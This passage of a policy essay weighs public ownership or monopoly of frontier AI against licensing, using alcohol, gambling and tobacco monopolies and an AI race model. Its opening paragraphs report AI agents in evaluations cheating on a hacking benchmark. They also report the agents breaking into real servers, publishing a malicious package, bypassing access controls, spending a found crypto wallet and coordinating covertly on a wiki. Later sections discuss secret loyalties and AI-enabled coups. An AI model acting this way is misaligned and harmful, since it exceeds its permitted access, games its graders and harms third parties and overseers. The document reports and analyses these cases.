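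The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of them had already got the required answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the grading program also checked the method, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first message, although one team had noticed some of the agents' activity in late May.

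Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins at real organisations, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers had told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one test Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

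Less serious incidents were more common. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October. One model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet using details it had found online, and OpenAI didn't discover this for more than two months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or avoided paying a fee to access data. Anthropic says these cases did very little damage.

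Checks on customers could not have prevented any of this. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the first three break-ins, but testers had left them off to see what the models could do. A law that required more testing before release would create more chances for such accidents, unless it also required developers to seal off their tests properly. Public ownership doesn't guarantee properly sealed tests either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported its own incident while testing Claude Mythos 5.

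Reporting rules also have gaps. After OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover such events. OpenAI has signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case doesn't fit neatly into either category. Ball would have regulators oversee whole companies, including the models they use only internally, instead of individual models.

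### Gates that already exist

Companies and governments already restrict access to AI without public ownership. Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to selected partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Fortune (2026). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. It chose organisations for which an attacker compromising their software would be catastrophic.

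Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public and has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that triggered the safeguards. Restricting a few capabilities can therefore leave a model almost as useful to ordinary users, though the difference would presumably be much larger on a test of hacking or virology.

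OpenAI gives more people access. Under its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), thousands of individual security workers can prove their identity to get a model that refuses fewer of their requests. Those who provide more evidence can apply for a version trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI wants to automate decisions about access using objective criteria, because it doesn't think anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

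Both schemes are closer to Ivan Bratt's ration book than to Systembolaget, because they give permission to particular people. That is a reason for caution, since people without a ration book committed most drunkenness offences. An approved AI user can likewise share an account, and a company can't learn from an identity check what somebody intends to do.

These restrictions may also help only temporarily. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The early partners therefore got a head start on repairing flaws. Because finding flaws is no longer the slow part, the benefit depends on how fast they install the repairs.

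The US government has shown that it can cut off access to AI models quickly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Other companies may now need a way to check their users' nationality, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

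The order did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, and said the demonstration it saw had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames personality clashes between the company and the administration. The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

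China has a more regular system. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The internet regulator had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard, companies should test each model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers they sample must be acceptable. Many of the forbidden answers are political, so passing is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone make a weapon. The rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered a research model like OpenAI's.

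Age checks are the most familiar way to restrict access. In November 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI estimates the age of ChatGPT's users from their behaviour, gives apparent minors a more restricted version, and lets adults it has misjudged prove their age. A teenager can get around either check by using a parent's account, much as they can get alcohol from Systembolaget by having an older friend buy it.

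### Would a licensed gate do as well as a public seller?

One clear advantage of a single seller is that a dangerous customer gets only one try. Suppose five licensed companies each catch 90 per cent of dangerous applicants, and their mistakes are independent. All five would refuse the same person 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so 41 per cent of dangerous applicants who apply to all five would get access from at least one. A single seller with the same check would give access to 10 per cent.

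The companies could get most of this advantage by sharing a register. If one licensing body checked each applicant for all five, only 10 per cent would get through, whoever owned the companies. But if the register failed, as Norsk Tipping's self-exclusion system did, there would be no second check. A shared register would also be a valuable target for thieves. And it would not prevent jailbreaks, because users could still choose the company with the weakest safeguards.

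The profit motive is a stronger argument for a public seller. In van Hoof's experiment, sellers checked identification much less often when a sale would earn them more. An AI company has a similar reason to approve a large customer. A large enough fine can deter illegal alcohol sales, but an AI company could never pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. If a customer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the expected damage is $1 million. The company might earn only $10,000 from that customer, but it has too little reason to refuse because it would bear only a fraction of the damage.

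Regulators would therefore have to test companies' checks before anything went wrong. Like the test customers who try to buy alcohol, testers with false identities could apply for restricted models or try to get dangerous help from models open to the public. A company that failed too often would lose its licence.

Ball proposes a lighter system in which the government would authorise and oversee private certifiers, who would check developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from winning business by being lenient. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Making certification voluntary is a weakness here, though, because a developer that declined it could still sell to anyone, and a single careless seller could enable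 a catastrophe. A licence would have to be compulsory to control access.

With compulsory licences, a shared register and regular tests, private companies could probably screen for catastrophic misuse about as well as a public seller. This is a judgement, because nobody has compared the two. A public body would still have to build the same checks, and public ownership wouldn't make them more accurate.

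The case for a public seller is stronger for dependence, because a private company usually earns more when people keep coming back. But a public seller would need funding that doesn't reward heavy use, and the utility that Schneier and Sanders propose would use its charges partly to pay for new infrastructure. People can also become attached to chatbots much less capable than frontier models. To reduce dependence as Systembolaget reduces drinking, a state would have to take over ordinary companion apps too, which a monopoly on frontier AI would leave in private hands.

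## Would a single public developer end the AI race, and at what cost?

A single public developer would end the AI race only if nobody else in the world could build frontier AI. An American monopoly would stop American companies from racing one another, but Chinese developers would still compete with it and might speed up in response. The monopoly would also try fewer ideas than several competing companies would. Some supporters of a monopoly want AI to advance more slowly, but safety research could slow down too.

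### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to explain how competition could make AI more dangerous. Several teams are trying to build the first extremely powerful AI, and each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The model has four quantities:

- Number of teams (n).
- Capability (c). This is a team's skill at building AI. It can be anything from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.
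- Safety (s). Each team chooses a level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Enmity (e). At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

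Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

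If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety. If µ and e are both 1 and there are two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from their formulas.

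| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

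Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model is useful for working out which changes would raise or lower the risk.

### What happens with one team

Setting n to 1 in the formula gives a misleading answer. If µ is 0.5 and e is 1, then by the formula a lone team would choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. But the formula applies only when cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning, and a lone team wins regardless. Under the model's other rules, it would choose total safety and the risk would be zero.

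That zero depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the only drawback of precautions is that a team may fall behind in the race. Real precautions also take money and time, and a minister might want results before an election even without a rival. The second assumption is that a developer that wants total safety knows how to achieve it. OpenAI's security team failed to understand the messages its agents were leaving one another, and a public monopoly could make the same mistake.

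A national monopoly would still leave at least two teams. If five Western companies competing with one Chinese project merged into a single American project, the number of teams would fall from six to two. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (e × n). Six teams with an enmity of one-third take the same precautions as two teams with an enmity of 1, because e × n is 2 in both cases. The merger would therefore reduce the risk only if enmity less than tripled. Enmity could more than triple if both governments came to see AI as a weapon.

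In the model, secrecy can also make a race safer, since the risk is lowest when nobody knows who is ahead. This is a problem for treaties, because inspectors who check that each side is keeping to a limit may also reveal how far it has got. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

### The difference from a marketing race

Cigarette companies in a marketing race and AI teams in this model each do something that would not be worth doing if their rivals stopped. A government can end a marketing race inside its own borders, and its citizens benefit even if foreign companies go on advertising elsewhere. But ending an AI race at home gives them much less protection, because an AI disaster in one country could harm people everywhere.

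A company that loses a marketing race can also try again next year. In the model of the AI race, the first team to finish wins the whole prize, so teams will risk a lot to be first. If a rival could match the winner a few months later, coming first would be worth less and teams would have less reason to cut back on safety.

A state-owned company can still race foreign rivals. South Korea's tobacco monopoly increased its marketing spending more than sevenfold when American brands arrived, though Taiwan's reported no increase. Governments would probably find foreign competition harder to ignore in AI than in cigarettes, because they worry that falling behind in AI would threaten their security.

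### The case for a world monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues designed MAGIC, their proposed treaty organisation, to have no rivals at home or abroad. They argue that safer AI carries a "safety tax": it takes longer to develop or can do less. Developers can make a system more capable and easier to sell by connecting it to the internet and giving it more computation, so careful developers lose customers to careless ones. A world monopoly could accept these drawbacks without losing anything to a competitor.

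MAGIC would begin by trying to match existing models with new ones that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. If it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence so far that safer designs will work. A monopoly would therefore give researchers time for work that might fail, and the worldwide ban on other developers would have to last as long as the research did.

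Some of this research could make matters worse if it leaked. For example, researchers might look for ways to get the same performance from smaller neural networks, which might be easier to understand. Outsiders could use the same methods to make the largest networks much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore check research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries.

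### Would one Western project provoke China?

A single Western project is easier to imagine than a world monopoly, but it would not include China. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the effect on racing very unclear. It tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A merger would remove competition between Western companies, but separate teams inside the project might still race one another. Regulation could also slow the companies without a merger. A monopoly would lose some incentives for safety that competition creates. Competing companies have reason to look for faults in rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also sell safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

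The best argument for a merger is that it could increase the American lead over China, which would let the United States slow down when AI became most dangerous. The race model supports this. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead therefore doubles the leader's safety, up to that maximum.

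Pooling all the companies' chips for one training run might help a merged project less than it seems. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) says that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation. Four equal companies that pooled their chips would have only four times as much as each had alone. Forethought adds that a merged project could lose time to bureaucracy and have fewer new ideas, and that China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might also refuse to pause it, however long its lead.

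Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American monopoly slowed to half its former speed while China kept its current pace, China would catch up in 14 months. If China responded to the merger by working one and a half times as fast, it would catch up in seven. A national monopoly could therefore make time for safety work, but perhaps not very much.

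Forethought thinks China would probably speed up and try harder to steal American models. This is plausible, since a merger would show how important the United States thinks AI is. But the note cites no evidence from Chinese policy, and China may already be working as fast as its supply of chips allows. The atomic bomb is only a partial precedent. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, so he was responding to a working weapon. An AI monopoly would need a public law to stop private companies, so China would know about it from the start.

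Governments could avoid provoking China by including it in a joint project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments might develop AGI together, but describes most of the work as unfinished. China's membership would remove the most important rival only if China also gave up its own projects and other members could check that it had.

### How quickly others catch up

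A monopoly might not keep its lead for long, even over developers that give their models away. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability. By this measure, on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

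The gap depends partly on when it is measured, because it grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Earlier models were 71 to 130 days behind at release. Developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer.

Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives an estimate from October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

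A model can be dangerous without being the best. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used such fixes to the Firefox browser to work out how to attack copies that didn't yet have them. It produced attacks that needed a single click from the victim, for six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

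Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. A monopoly created in December 2026 would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro in circulation, which scores 337 on Raschka's index, against 368 for the best public model. A ban could stop only future open-weight models, and an American ban wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that make many of the best ones.

A closed monopoly might still make it harder for others to follow. Some developers train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and they couldn't do this if the monopoly kept its best models to itself. But then the public couldn't use those models either, and the followers could still make discoveries of their own.

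Followers also benefit from falling costs. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better model for just over $5 million, according to Goldstein and Salib. Critics point out that the smaller figure leaves out the research that made the training cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that later developers can copy DeepSeek's methods without paying for the research.

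According to a 2024 estimate, the cost of training a language model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $125 million after two years and about $44 million after three. The models also become easier to run. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year.

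A rival could also steal the monopoly's model. A single project would have fewer systems to secure than several companies, and more money and government help to secure them. But Forethought argues that it would also be a more attractive target, and might face serious attacks before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have many staff and buildings, which would give thieves more ways in. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

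Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's computers cut off from the internet and its scientists divided into groups that know only part of the work. They cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose secret from the public although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb, passed its design to the Soviet Union, the most important rival.

### What enforcement would take

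To stop others from catching up, a monopoly would need to control chips, large training runs and the publication of weights in every country able to train frontier AI. It would also have to protect its own models from theft.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes first measuring all the computation that developers use to train and run large AI systems. Governments would then set firm limits on the computation used for training and for running them. The law would enforce some of these limits, and security features in AI chips, like those in modern phones, would enforce others. Aguirre thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. He wants the limits to keep anyone from building AGI for now, not to support a monopoly, but a monopoly would need similar controls over everyone else.

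Norway can't close a casino in another country, so it orders banks to stop gambling payments. Similarly, a government that can't close a foreign AI laboratory could try to stop its supply of chips. AI controls would be stronger than Norway's in some ways and weaker in others.

| | Blocking gambling payments | Limiting AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | Banks in one country | Chipmakers, cloud companies and governments in many countries |
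| When the control works | At every payment | When someone buys chips or starts a large training run |
| How people get round it | Other ways to pay | Hidden chips, smaller training runs, or a country outside the agreement |
| What one failure costs | Someone gambles without the state company's loss limits | A dangerous model may spread around the world |

Large training runs are easier to notice than payments to a casino because they need enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, and that the quickest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Inspectors who watched construction sites and chip deliveries might therefore have months of warning. They would have less if a developer used chips it already owned, or if better methods let it train a dangerous model in a small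 data centre.

Gamblers need to pay a foreign casino repeatedly, so a bank has many chances to stop them. But someone who downloads an AI model can run it on their own computer without contacting its maker again. Chip controls could limit how many copies a person ran, but they wouldn't remove the model.

A gambling monopoly can also succeed even if many gamblers play elsewhere. Norsk Tipping says it has 65 per cent of Norway's online casino market, and its players may lose less money than they would on a foreign site. Stopping 65 per cent of dangerous AI projects could still leave one that causes a catastrophe. An AI monopoly would need far better enforcement than Norway's, including abroad, where Norway has none.

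Finke assumes that countries in an agreement couldn't shut down one another's data centres, and that a powerful country would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Some researchers have proposed giving each member a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development. This would be stronger control than any gambling regulator has over a foreign casino, but governments would have to agree to let a rival switch off their computers.

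### What fewer developers would cost

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If AI were a natural monopoly, competition might eventually leave only one private company anyway, and a public monopoly could save the cost of training several similar models.

Goldstein and Salib argue that frontier AI isn't a natural monopoly. Training a frontier model is expensive, but the market is large enough to pay for several. In their example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion of revenue. Companies also depend less on user data than they once did. They now improve models largely by training them on hard problems whose answers a computer can check, so a company with more customers doesn't automatically build a better model. Customers may also want more than one model, because some are better at writing code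 and others at mathematics.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, a government would have to keep suppressing new competitors, because the market would keep producing them. It would also lose the discoveries those competitors might have made. Goldstein and Salib argue that even leading experts can't predict which research will succeed, so many companies need to make large bets, most of which will fail. In 2017, for example, Google had the money, the computers and the transformer (the design behind modern language models), but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

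Suppose there are four approaches to a problem, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. If four companies each try a different one, the chance that at least one works is 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 20 per cent for a project that tries only one. A monopoly could also reach 59 per cent by paying for all four. The Manhattan Project similarly developed several ways to enrich uranium while also making plutonium. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC could consist of up to nine laboratories with independent scientific direction, though they accept that more laboratories would be harder to secure and control.

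The harder problem is whether a monopoly would keep funding an approach that its leaders doubted. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, thinks it wouldn't. In a market, a founder whom one investor rejects can ask another. Under nationalisation, officials would decide which technical ideas and uses of AI to support, and Thierer expects them to protect existing arrangements. He also thinks nationalisation would weaken the United States against China, because he credits America's technological lead to private competition.

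Much of Thierer's evidence comes from regulated private companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' routes and fares until the late 1970s, when its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, concluded that it served the airlines' interests too well and should be abolished. This example counts against close regulation of private AI companies at least as much as against public ownership. Thierer also says that communications markets stagnated under protected monopolies. Customers may have had few choices, but AT&T's telephone monopoly funded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947.

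Some advocates of strict limits would welcome slower progress. Aguirre wants to stop work on AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to develop more limited tools for medicine, science and education instead. Aguirre would therefore see a monopoly that discovered less about AGI as a partial success. People would still lose the benefits of a safe general system, but the limited tools might provide many of them.

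This reply is weaker for safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make AI safe sooner than a single centralised one. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is four years away and a way to control it is six years away, leaving two years of uncontrolled danger. If a monopoly did both kinds of research at half speed, they would take eight and twelve years, and the dangerous period would grow to four years. If it halved the speed of only the dangerous work, the method of control would arrive two years before it was needed. A monopoly that wanted to reduce the danger would therefore have to slow capability research more than safety research, which is difficult when the same experiments serve both.

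Studies of liquor stores provide little evidence about how productive a public AI laboratory would be. Seim and Waldfogel could measure waste in Pennsylvania because they knew what the shops sold and what private shops cost to run, but nobody can count the discoveries a laboratory failed to make. Pennsylvania also paid its shop workers about twice as much as private employers did elsewhere, whereas a government laboratory might struggle to match the salaries of AI companies.

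Sequencing the human genome is a closer comparison. A public project began in 1990, and a private company, Celera, entered in 1998 promising to finish sooner. The public project brought its timetable forward, and the two announced drafts together in June 2000. The rivalry seems to have sped up the public scientists. But Celera used the public project's data, so we can't tell from this case how fast either would have worked alone.

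## Would a government that owned frontier AI restrain it?

A government that owned frontier AI could restrain it more directly than a regulator could, but would also lose more money by doing so. The alcohol, tobacco and gambling monopolies suggest ways to weaken that conflict of interest. They offer little guidance on a second danger, that whoever controls the most capable AI might use it against the legislators, courts and voters who should oversee them.

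### A dividend for every voter

At current valuations, the 5 per cent dividend in Senator Sanders's bill would come to $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If Congress then required longer safety tests and the delay lowered the companies' value by 20 per cent, the dividend would fall by about $206 a person, or $824 for a family of four. The family would notice the smaller payment but not a disaster that the tests had prevented.

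The sum is about 5 per cent of federal spending, not far below the 7 per cent of revenue that China's central government gets from tobacco. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders wants the fund's growth to pay eventually for health care, education and housing. Hospitals and universities could then have the same interest in AI profits that Norwegian charities had in slot machine profits.

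Sanders cites Alaska as a model because it has for decades paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. Alaskans are very attached to the payment. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 per cent rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state services. But Alaska's fund invests around the world, so a bad year for oil companies hardly affects the dividend, whereas Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares.

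It isn't clear where the cash would come from either. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill. Asked what would happen if they stayed unprofitable, Sanders said, "We will see what happens." If the companies paid the money as ordinary dividends, they would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion a year. If the fund instead sold 5 per cent of its shares each year to pay the dividend, the public's stake would fall from half of the companies to about 30 per cent in ten years, reducing the voting power that the bill is supposed to give the public.

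### Can votes outweigh the money?

Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, that a government with shares in AI companies would have reason to relax rules, hold back the companies' competitors and promote AI even where it does little good. If the public fund holding those shares gained whenever the chip designer Nvidia grew, its managers would support chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as any private investor. The two also suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in shares.

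Their main precedent is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns large stakes in oil companies and has not made them greener. The comparison is imperfect because the fund invests only abroad, so Norway doesn't write most of the rules for the companies it holds. Equinor is a closer match, since the Norwegian state owns this oil company directly and also licenses its drilling. The fund has excluded tobacco makers since 2010, which shows that a state investor can put other aims above returns. But it did this by selling its shares, and Sanders's commission would lose its votes if it sold its own.

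Sen. Bernie Sanders says the public would have votes as well as an income. A release from his office says Americans must be able to "slow it down", and his article promises the public equal representation on each company's board. With half the seats, public directors could block a plan, but they would need a vote from the other side to pass one of their own. Managers also make many decisions without consulting the board.

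Public directors' use of the veto would depend on whether they counted harm to the public as well as the fund's returns. Suppose a new model would add $100 billion to a company's value, but its expected harm to the public is $80 billion. Private shareholders would vote for it because they would gain. A commission that considered only the fund would also vote for it, because the fund's share of the gain would be $50 billion. A commission that also counted the harm would see a net loss of $30 billion and veto the model.

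The best argument for Sanders's plan is that a public owner has better reason than a private one to take the harm into account, because the people who own the fund are also the people who would suffer. The plan's weakness is that the same seven commissioners would be responsible for both the public's safety and the source of its yearly payments, and voters could check on the payments much more easily than on their safety.

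Schneier and Nathan Sanders would separate these aims, using taxes to share the wealth and a public AI model to put pressure on companies. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use. Such a tax would still give the treasury an interest in heavy AI use, though not in the companies' share prices. Their example of a public model is Apertus, built by Swiss researchers. They admit it doesn't seriously compete with the best private models. It may show companies how to be more open, but it can't stop them from releasing something dangerous.

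Another way to separate the aims would be to give the commission a veto but no dividend. British governments did something similar in the 1980s, when they kept "golden shares" that let them block takeovers of companies they had privatised. The commission would then be a shareholder with no financial interest in the company's profits, which would extend the principle of disinterested management from managers to owners.

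### Small stakes and friends in government

The Trump administration has taken smaller stakes in many more companies, 41 by December 2026 according to *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (CBS News, 2026). It may take stakes in AI developers next. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading company give the government a 5 per cent stake. Senator Sanders told the Associated Press that he thinks offers of this size are meant to "buy off the public" (Newsday, 2026).

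A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion, a figure Techdirt quotes. That is $125 per American, and a yearly payout of 5 per cent would give each person about $6. Few voters would oppose a safety law to protect $6 a year, so a small stake is more likely to influence officials than the public.

In 2025 the chipmaker Intel gave the US government 9.9 per cent of its shares. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports on board papers that came out through a shareholder lawsuit. According to these papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that the board should consider what a friendly administration could do for Intel, "including with customers". The government had leverage because it controlled grants that Intel was expecting,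 and Congress had not intended Intel to give up shares for them.

The papers give only Intel's side, and the full meeting notes remain under seal at Intel's request. If the papers are accurate, the government was offering to favour a company because it was a part-owner, which is what Schneier and Nathan Sanders fear.

A stake in Nvidia would create a sharper conflict of interest. The Commerce Department administers American controls on chip exports, and most proposals for an AI monopoly rely on such controls to hold back rivals. If Nvidia were worth $5 trillion and the government owned a tenth of it, an export rule that cut the company's value by 10 per cent would reduce the value of the government's stake by $50 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026), President Trump had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia at the start of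 December. Nobody had published a size or price for the stake by then.

Members of Trump's cabinet disagree about what to do with shares in AI companies. Munis writes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Bessent's plan could leave the government without shareholder votes and give millions of families a reason to want AI companies to grow.

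### What Thailand and the Nordic countries suggest

Thailand kept its cigarette company off the committee that sets health policy, but the ministry that owned the company still controlled the cigarette tax. A country that owned an AI developer could make the same mistake if a safety authority controlled testing but the department that owned the developer still decided how much computation it could use or which chips it could export. The authority would need the final say over every rule that could seriously slow the developer.

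Norway's culture ministry restrained gambling without this separation. A defence or commerce department would probably find it harder to restrain AI, because it would see AI as a source of national strength as well as income.

Systembolaget has no sales target, but an AI developer might have a target for users, revenue or the date it reaches AGI. A project founded to build AGI before China would have such a target from the start, even if it earned no revenue.

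*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run such a project, without taking a position on whether it should. It recommends that leaders keep the option of giving up the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. That option is real only if people can recommend stopping without losing their jobs or budgets.

The agency's funding matters for the same reason. If it kept what users paid for access, it could hire more people whenever it approved more customers. The government could avoid this by giving the agency a fixed grant and sending the payments to the general budget, as Finland now does with its gambling profits. The treasury would still have an interest in sales, but the officials deciding who gets access would not.

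Those officials might also misuse their own access. Oregon's liquor managers could buy rare bourbon unnoticed because nobody recorded who got which bottle. Staff with early access to an unreleased AI model could trade on its output or use it to break into computers. A public developer should record who uses each model, for what purpose and with which safeguards switched off. It could publish how many people in each agency have access and give the names only to a legislative committee, since a public list would help foreign spies choose targets. An outside body should keep the records, so that the people named in them can't alter them.

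### Power over the overseers

If Systembolaget defied Sweden's parliament, the government could replace its managers and the police could arrest them. Running 452 liquor shops would not help the managers resist. A monopolist of frontier AI might be better at hacking, surveillance and military planning than anyone who tried to remove it.

Governments have always needed people to enforce their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow a government they no longer support. In August 1991, for example, a coup attempt by Soviet officials failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that took over the work of soldiers and intelligence analysts would weaken this check. They might also let a government predict protests and break them up before they grew.

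An automated army could be dangerous even under a government that meant no harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that plotters might take control of the army's AI through political manoeuvring, hidden instructions from insiders or hacking. In the extreme case, one country, company or person could end up with almost all the world's power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar study these risks in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader could replace officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army or government later adopts. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access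 to the strongest capabilities.

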